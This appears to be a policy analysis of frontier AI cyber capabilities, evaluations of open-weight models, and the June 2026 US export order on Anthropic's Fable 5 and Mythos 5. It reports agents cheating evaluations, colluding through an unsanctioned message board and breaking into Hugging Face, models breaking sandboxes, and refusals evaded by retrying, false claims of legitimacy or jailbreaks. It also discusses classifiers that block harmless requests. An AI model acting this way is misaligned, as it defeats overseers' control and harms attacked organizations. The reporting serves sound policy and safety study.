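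| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 39% (GPT-5.5: 71%) | None mentioned, and no version with refusals removed |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks: similar to closed models released four or five months earlier | No special effort to raise scores |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench: 32%. Simulated corporate network: 17 of 32 steps on average (best US models: 28.5) | None mentioned |

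CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of the set and estimated the rest. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack on the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, but that network had no active defenders.

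It is hard to know how much the institutes missed by not fine-tuning the models, but removing refusals would probably have changed the models' cyber scores very little. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop exploits when the task had no malicious framing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying.

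Training for hacking might have mattered more. AISI expects its setup only slightly underestimated the open models' maximum ability, which fits OpenAI's result. But OpenAI tested one model, using 264 training tasks, and its finding may not hold for the stronger open models of 2026.

CAISI's summary scores have the same limitation. CAISI combines a model's test results using item response theory, a method from exam design that gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. On the scale of its cyber charts:

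chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about ten times in eleven. The method assigns each model a single capability score, so the score for GLM-5.2 describes the model as Z.AI released it. Attackers might be able to produce a stronger version by fine-tuning it.

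The institutes' comparisons also make closed models look more useful to an attacker than they are. CAISI tested the leading US models without the system-level safeguards that ordinary users face. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that on a hard version of Cybench, the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6 percent of attempts and solved only 9.4 percent, while the much cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash solved up to 86.4 percent. An attacker who could not get around Sol's refusals would have done far better with the DeepSeek model.

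Private testers have also looked at Chinese open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.2's successor had succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but had also cheated, so a test can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

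### Budgets, later tools and saturated tests

A model's score depends on how much the tester spends. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of Cybench with a spending cap of $0.80 and 86.4 percent with a cap of $2.10. AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, but an attempt at the simulated corporate network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help only if retrying improves the result, and V4 Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier.

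The results also depend on the tester's skill, particularly for fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many ways and that testers have little shared infrastructure. OpenAI could use one of the best training systems in the world, but a small developer or a government institute may get much less capability from the same weights. A weak fine-tuning test could be worse than none if it led a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

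*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the related problem that evaluations may be better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. A failed attack by testers is reassuring only if they were at least as capable as the attackers they had in mind, so developers should state which attackers those are.

Tools and training methods also improve after a model's weights are released. Developers have since worked hard to fix the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI attributed recent gains particularly to models working on their own for longer. Someone who applied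 newer methods to the gpt-oss weights might therefore achieve stronger cyber capability than OpenAI did.

A test also stops being useful when every model fails it or the best ones nearly always pass. In 2025, all the models scored zero without hints on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the ranges could not show whether fine-tuning had brought gpt-oss closer to success. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on high school challenges in its model card because they were too easy.

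Harder tests are also becoming too easy. *Beyond Success Rate* found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of the Cybench challenges. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. Open-weight models have more room to improve on such tests, but a test that the leading models always pass cannot measure how far behind the open-weight models are.

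### The marginal-risk argument

Testers still have to decide what result should stop a release. Many developers look at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If people can already download a comparable model, withholding another one gives up its benefits and protects almost nobody. BIS applied similar reasoning in the AI diffusion rule by letting the threshold for closed models rise with the best open model.

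The argument is sound for a single release, but the standard of comparison changes as new open models come out. OpenAI's biology tests first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss generally scored higher. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

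Suppose the best open model solves 20 percent of a hacking test, and every developer considers a gain of up to 5 points acceptable. After ten releases that each gain 5 points, the best open model would solve 70 percent, although no developer had released a model more than 5 points better than the best one already available. Real gains can be larger. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which came out only a month earlier.

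Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A fixed limit would stop the gradual rise if developers set it in advance and did not move it when a competitor released something stronger. Publishing the criteria, as METR asked OpenAI to do, would make it easier to tell whether developers had kept to the limit.

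Comparisons with other models also have technical problems. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open models, so it underestimated their worst case and probably overstated what gpt-oss added in biology. But a release can also add risks that capability scores don't measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models.

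A wave of critical software flaws became public in October 2026, making the absolute level of risk harder to ignore. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize. Closed models can also find flaws, so the wave is not evidence that open-weight models were responsible. But it weakens the case for treating each small increase in open models' hacking ability as harmless.

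### Weights that resist retraining

Developers could publish capable models more safely if the weights resisted harmful retraining, a property known as tamper resistance. However, Tse and colleagues report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes an attacker could make. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, so a defense that survives a short test may only force an attacker to train for longer.

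*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a method of partial protection. The developer leaves most of the weights open to ordinary fine-tuning and protects a small part that matters for safety. The method is not meant to stop attackers who replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that doing so costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. It may deter casual misuse, but a foreign intelligence service could probably afford the extra cost.

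Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Halving is a mild measure, so removing the material entirely might still work. Filtering is probably harder for hacking, because much of the skill comes from learning to program, and few developers would publish a model that programs badly.

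## 2025 to 2026: evidence that frontier models can carry out cyberattacks

BIS's January 2025 AI diffusion rule listed cyberattacks among several dangers but cited no cyber tests or incidents. Within a year and a half, Anthropic had caught a state-linked group using its model to break into organizations, and government testers had seen models take over simulated company networks. Cyber risk became the main reason for controlling models. Most of the evidence concerns closed models, which are better at hacking than the open-weight models that government institutes have tested.

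### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

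The group had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets, approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

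Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The hackers used the model over the internet, without having its weights, and got past its refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. An export control on weights would not have stopped this campaign. However, Anthropic could investigate it and close the accounts only because it ran the model itself.

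### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so they could secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). It called this program Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). It later added partners whose code many other organizations rely on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

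By the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the model's skill at finding them came directly from its general ability to understand and modify complex software.

Later versions improved further. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent, Mythos Preview 69 percent and Mythos 5 78 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

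A model may have read about a published flaw during training, so its record on new flaws is better evidence of its ability. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to check the Firefox browser for bugs. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

### AISI's simulated networks

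AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack without human help. Its main test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI used this test to compare open and closed models. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

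In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The July result for Claude Opus 5 comes from AISI findings that the blogger onyxdigital described in *It was in the system card*.

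| Date | Model | Attempts that completed the 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 |

AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT section, but the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Kovacs reported that by December, two OpenAI models had completed the hardest range AISI had built.

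AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is uncertain by how much, because AISI had only six tasks longer than eight hours and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

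The ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

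### Tests and break-ins on real systems

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new scaffold that the researchers built, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were good at searching systematically and attacking several targets in parallel. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

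Newer models have also found previously unknown flaws in current products. The testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any vulnerabilities (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found and exploited new flaws in a widely used database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, although the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox. Neither model solved a challenge at the hardest level, and Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection, scoring 52 percent to Sol's 51.

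Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless rated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI based the rating on its own evaluation, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

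In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for the evaluator METR. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt wrote that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats. The incident is strong evidence that models can attack a real organization without anyone directing them to. Export controls would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running its own models.

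### What attackers have done so far

The evidence of actual harm is less striking. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

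The number of exploited vulnerabilities seems to have roughly doubled because researchers found more vulnerabilities while the share that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4 percent. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 700 of 50,000 vulnerabilities and about 1,400 of 100,000.

These figures are a limited measure of harm. One exploited flaw may affect a single company or millions of people, and victims of espionage may not find out for years. Much of the increase in recorded flaws also reflects the work of defenders, who report flaws so that companies can fix them. The count of exploited flaws does not measure how many attackers used AI. The case for controls in 2026 therefore rested more on what models could do than on measured damage.

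### How much of the ability lies in the weights

An attacker needs model weights, a scaffold, computing power for each attempt and people skilled enough to direct the work. A control on weights restricts only the first. If most of the ability came from the other three, withholding the weights would achieve little.

Computing power is the easiest of these to study, because testers can run the same model with different token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the limit raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

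success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens per attempt)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, reaching 55 percent would take 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the tasks one recent model could reliably complete from about 40 minutes to about four hours. That sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or roughly a year of progress from new models at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The comparison is approximate because AISI measured that rate at the lower token limit.

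A model could therefore pass a capability test for export on a small budget but do much better when its user spends more. The cost would not deter a serious attacker, because AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens in the joint study cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Extra computing power does not replace a good model. AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets when using the same type of scaffold. With a limit of 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview got six steps further on average than Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones".

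The two versions of Mythos Preview are a closer comparison. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the conflicting early judgments of the model to people having tested an earlier version. A license that names a model would therefore need to specify which version of the weights it covers.

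Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its public Fable model and its restricted Mythos model are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When classifiers block a risky cyber request to Fable, an older model answers instead, according to Pogorelec. Someone who obtained the weights could run the model without those classifiers and would in effect have Mythos, which is another reason to focus on the weights.

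AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's own ability. A UK government trial of AI for cyber defense, described in *When AI leaves the lab*, found that "the model matters less than how it’s used". With a well-designed system, many frontier and near-frontier models performed similarly at scanning code for flaws.

That finding may not extend to exploiting the flaws. Opus 5.5 came within about eight points of Mythos 5.2 at rediscovering vulnerabilities, whereas Opus 4.8 was 38 points behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model more easily in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

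Scaffolds are also easier to obtain than frontier weights. The group that used Claude in 2025 relied mostly on open-source security tools, and its development work was mainly connecting them to the model. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, which ended its access to Claude through them, but the group could still use its framework with another model.

The evidence on human skill is the weakest because none of these tests varied the operator's skill while keeping the model the same. Anthropic expects that less experienced groups can now potentially run large attacks like the 2025 campaign. But a well-resourced state group ran that campaign, and its operators still chose the targets and checked the model's claims. Astra's lack of progress at evading detection also suggests that experienced operators remain valuable against a defended network.

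A foreign intelligence service already has skilled operators, and it can build a scaffold and pay for computing. It is most likely to lack frontier weights, so withholding them could reduce what it can do unsupervised. The effect may be brief, since AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. An attacker could make up some of that difference by spending more on each attempt, although weaker models tend to gain less from the extra spending.

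## June 2026: the US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless it had a license. The order lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model for national security reasons. The main concern was cyberattack. Commerce restricted API access, which the AI diffusion rule had not restricted, and the dispute did not involve anyone sending weights abroad.

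### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order provided for a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber capabilities before release, with a framework due by August 1, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed.

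Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work and offered Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

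Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the requirement to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States.

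The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic shut off both for everyone that day because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult even with more notice. Many people use a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may know which business holds the account but not who typed the request. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a sales platform or coding tool might call the restricted models automatically on behalf of a foreign employee or contractor. Location is little help, because many people live outside their country of nationality. If the ordinary deemed export rule applied, Anthropic would also have had to separate US permanent residents, whom that rule does not cover, from other foreign nationals.

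### The two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models' capabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe evidence for that risk. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

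Mayer Brown, summarizing press reports, says the fear is that a bypass would give users the model's unrestricted ability to find zero-day vulnerabilities and write working exploits. The fear is reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards.

Anthropic thought the Amazon finding fell far short of that. In its first statement, it said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned on June 12. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker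 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic attributed the finding to how it sets its classifiers, which block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak may therefore get some of those probably harmless requests past the classifiers without unlocking dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind.

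Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. But its claims are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check them against the models Anthropic named. They are better supported than the government's account of the same incident, which came without technical evidence.

The government's broader concern is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks, and a narrow bypass may be the first step toward a wider one. But the same concern applies to any hosted model with strong hacking abilities, so it does not explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

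Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models (Fortune, 2026). The speculation is based on the history of that dispute rather than on anything known about Lutnick's decision.

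Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied that standard to every developer. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government on June 14 to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

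### The partial release and the new safeguards

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he had decided "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

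Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. That makes sense if who uses a model matters more than how strong its safeguards are. Commerce could examine a short list of organizations, but not Fable 5's public users. Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Many of its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access on June 30.

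To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. However, the new classifier also interrupts harmless programming and debugging more often.

According to Anthropic, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, that is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to shut the model off.

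Anthropic also promised closer cooperation. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers and report significant jailbreaks quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
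- how many different offensive tasks it unlocks
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first two. With an agreed scale, Commerce and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same measurements in June.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick said on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). His statement leaves unclear how much the classifier and the promises of cooperation each influenced the decision.

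### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also announced a restricted launch on June 26, the day of the second letter. It had previewed its new model, GPT-5.6, to the government, and at the government's request it gave the model first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it shared with officials. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step toward a wider release in the following weeks, and Axios reported that the company did not consider such government reviews sustainable.

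Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6. That seems too strong, because Mayer Brown describes a request and mentions no license requirement. Still, OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse, since it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. The episode slightly weakens the theory that officials were concerned only about Anthropic. The government later worked out a more regular review of new models under the June 2 executive order.

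### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in China, Russia or certain other countries.

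The first provision has procedural requirements. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Under the same section, officials are supposed to consider a technology's development abroad, so Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could do the same work is legally relevant.

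The order is broader than the concern behind the second provision. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But Lutnick required a license for foreigners of every nationality and for any use, and the firm knew of no precedent for that. Just Security explains that Commerce normally uses is-informed letters to restrict a US company's dealings with particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of semiconductor equipment. Such letters often come before a public rule.

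Commerce could defend the wider restriction by pointing out that a Chinese intelligence service can open an account through a front company in another country. This is a real problem, but a foreign service could also use an account registered to an American, which the order did not cover. A worldwide restriction on foreigners would therefore block many harmless users and still let foreign intelligence services get access.

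It is also unclear what item Commerce was controlling. The 2025 rule covered model weights, but Mayer Brown writes that treating an AI model itself as controlled technology would be new. Under the EAR definition, technology must be needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one for these models. The definition mentions "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996 and was not about AI. Mayer Brown suggests that the order may have been aimed more narrowly at what these two models could produce for an attacker, rather than at AI models in general.

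### Whether API access is an export

A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 through an API receives only the model's answers, and BIS had long treated similar arrangements as outside export control. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown lists a third opinion, from 2011, and notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026 and that companies widely relied on them.

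Lutnick's order departed from this position by treating remote use of a model as a release of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the change as an expansion from transfers of sensitive technology to "the mere usage" of AI models.

The best argument for Commerce is probably that the older position depended on the user not receiving controlled technology. If a model's answer contains detailed instructions for building an exploit, the answer might be controlled, as Rozenshtein has argued. But that would support requiring a license for certain answers to certain people, not for a Canadian lawyer who uses the model to summarize documents.

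Congress was already considering a law to give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also find that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

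Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this authority. A vote in one chamber is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that an agency may already have. The inference is somewhat stronger here because the bill would add the words "or remotely access" to section 4813(a)(15), the part of the 2018 act about informing individual companies that they need a license. Lutnick sent that kind of notice, and the section does not currently mention remote access.

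The bill would have left some objections to the June order unresolved. It covers remote access only to items already under US export jurisdiction, so Commerce would still have to explain why a model is such an item. Commerce would also have to keep the relevant committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval.

The Senate has not passed the bill. PolicySoup's legislation tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists it with the Senate Banking Committee. In June, Representative Lawler of New York proposed adding it to another House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

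In November 2026, BIS avoided much of this dispute by addressing remote access to chips through a rule that still controls their shipment. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it, so the legal status of ordinary API access to a model remains uncertain.

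### The customer's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

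Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The lawsuit therefore produced no ruling on whether Commerce can treat a model as a controlled item or API access as an export. A similar order would face the same objections, but to get a ruling, a company would again have to sue quickly and then continue the case after the government backed down.

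### How the order differed from the 2025 rule

| | AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Order of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled activity | Transfer of weights | Use of the models by foreign nationals, including through an API |
| Models covered | Closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Reason for choosing them | Training compute | A reported way past the safeguards and the risk of diversion |
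| Developer's foreign staff | Permanent employees exempt at companies based in listed countries | Covered until June 26 for Mythos 5 and June 30 for Fable 5 |
| Enforcement | None | 18 days |

Suppose a US company has an engineer in Toronto who uses a closed model to check code for flaws. Under the 2025 rule, the engineer could use the model through an API regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Under the June order, the engineer could use Fable 5 only if Anthropic had a license, but could switch to GPT-5.5, which didn't require one.

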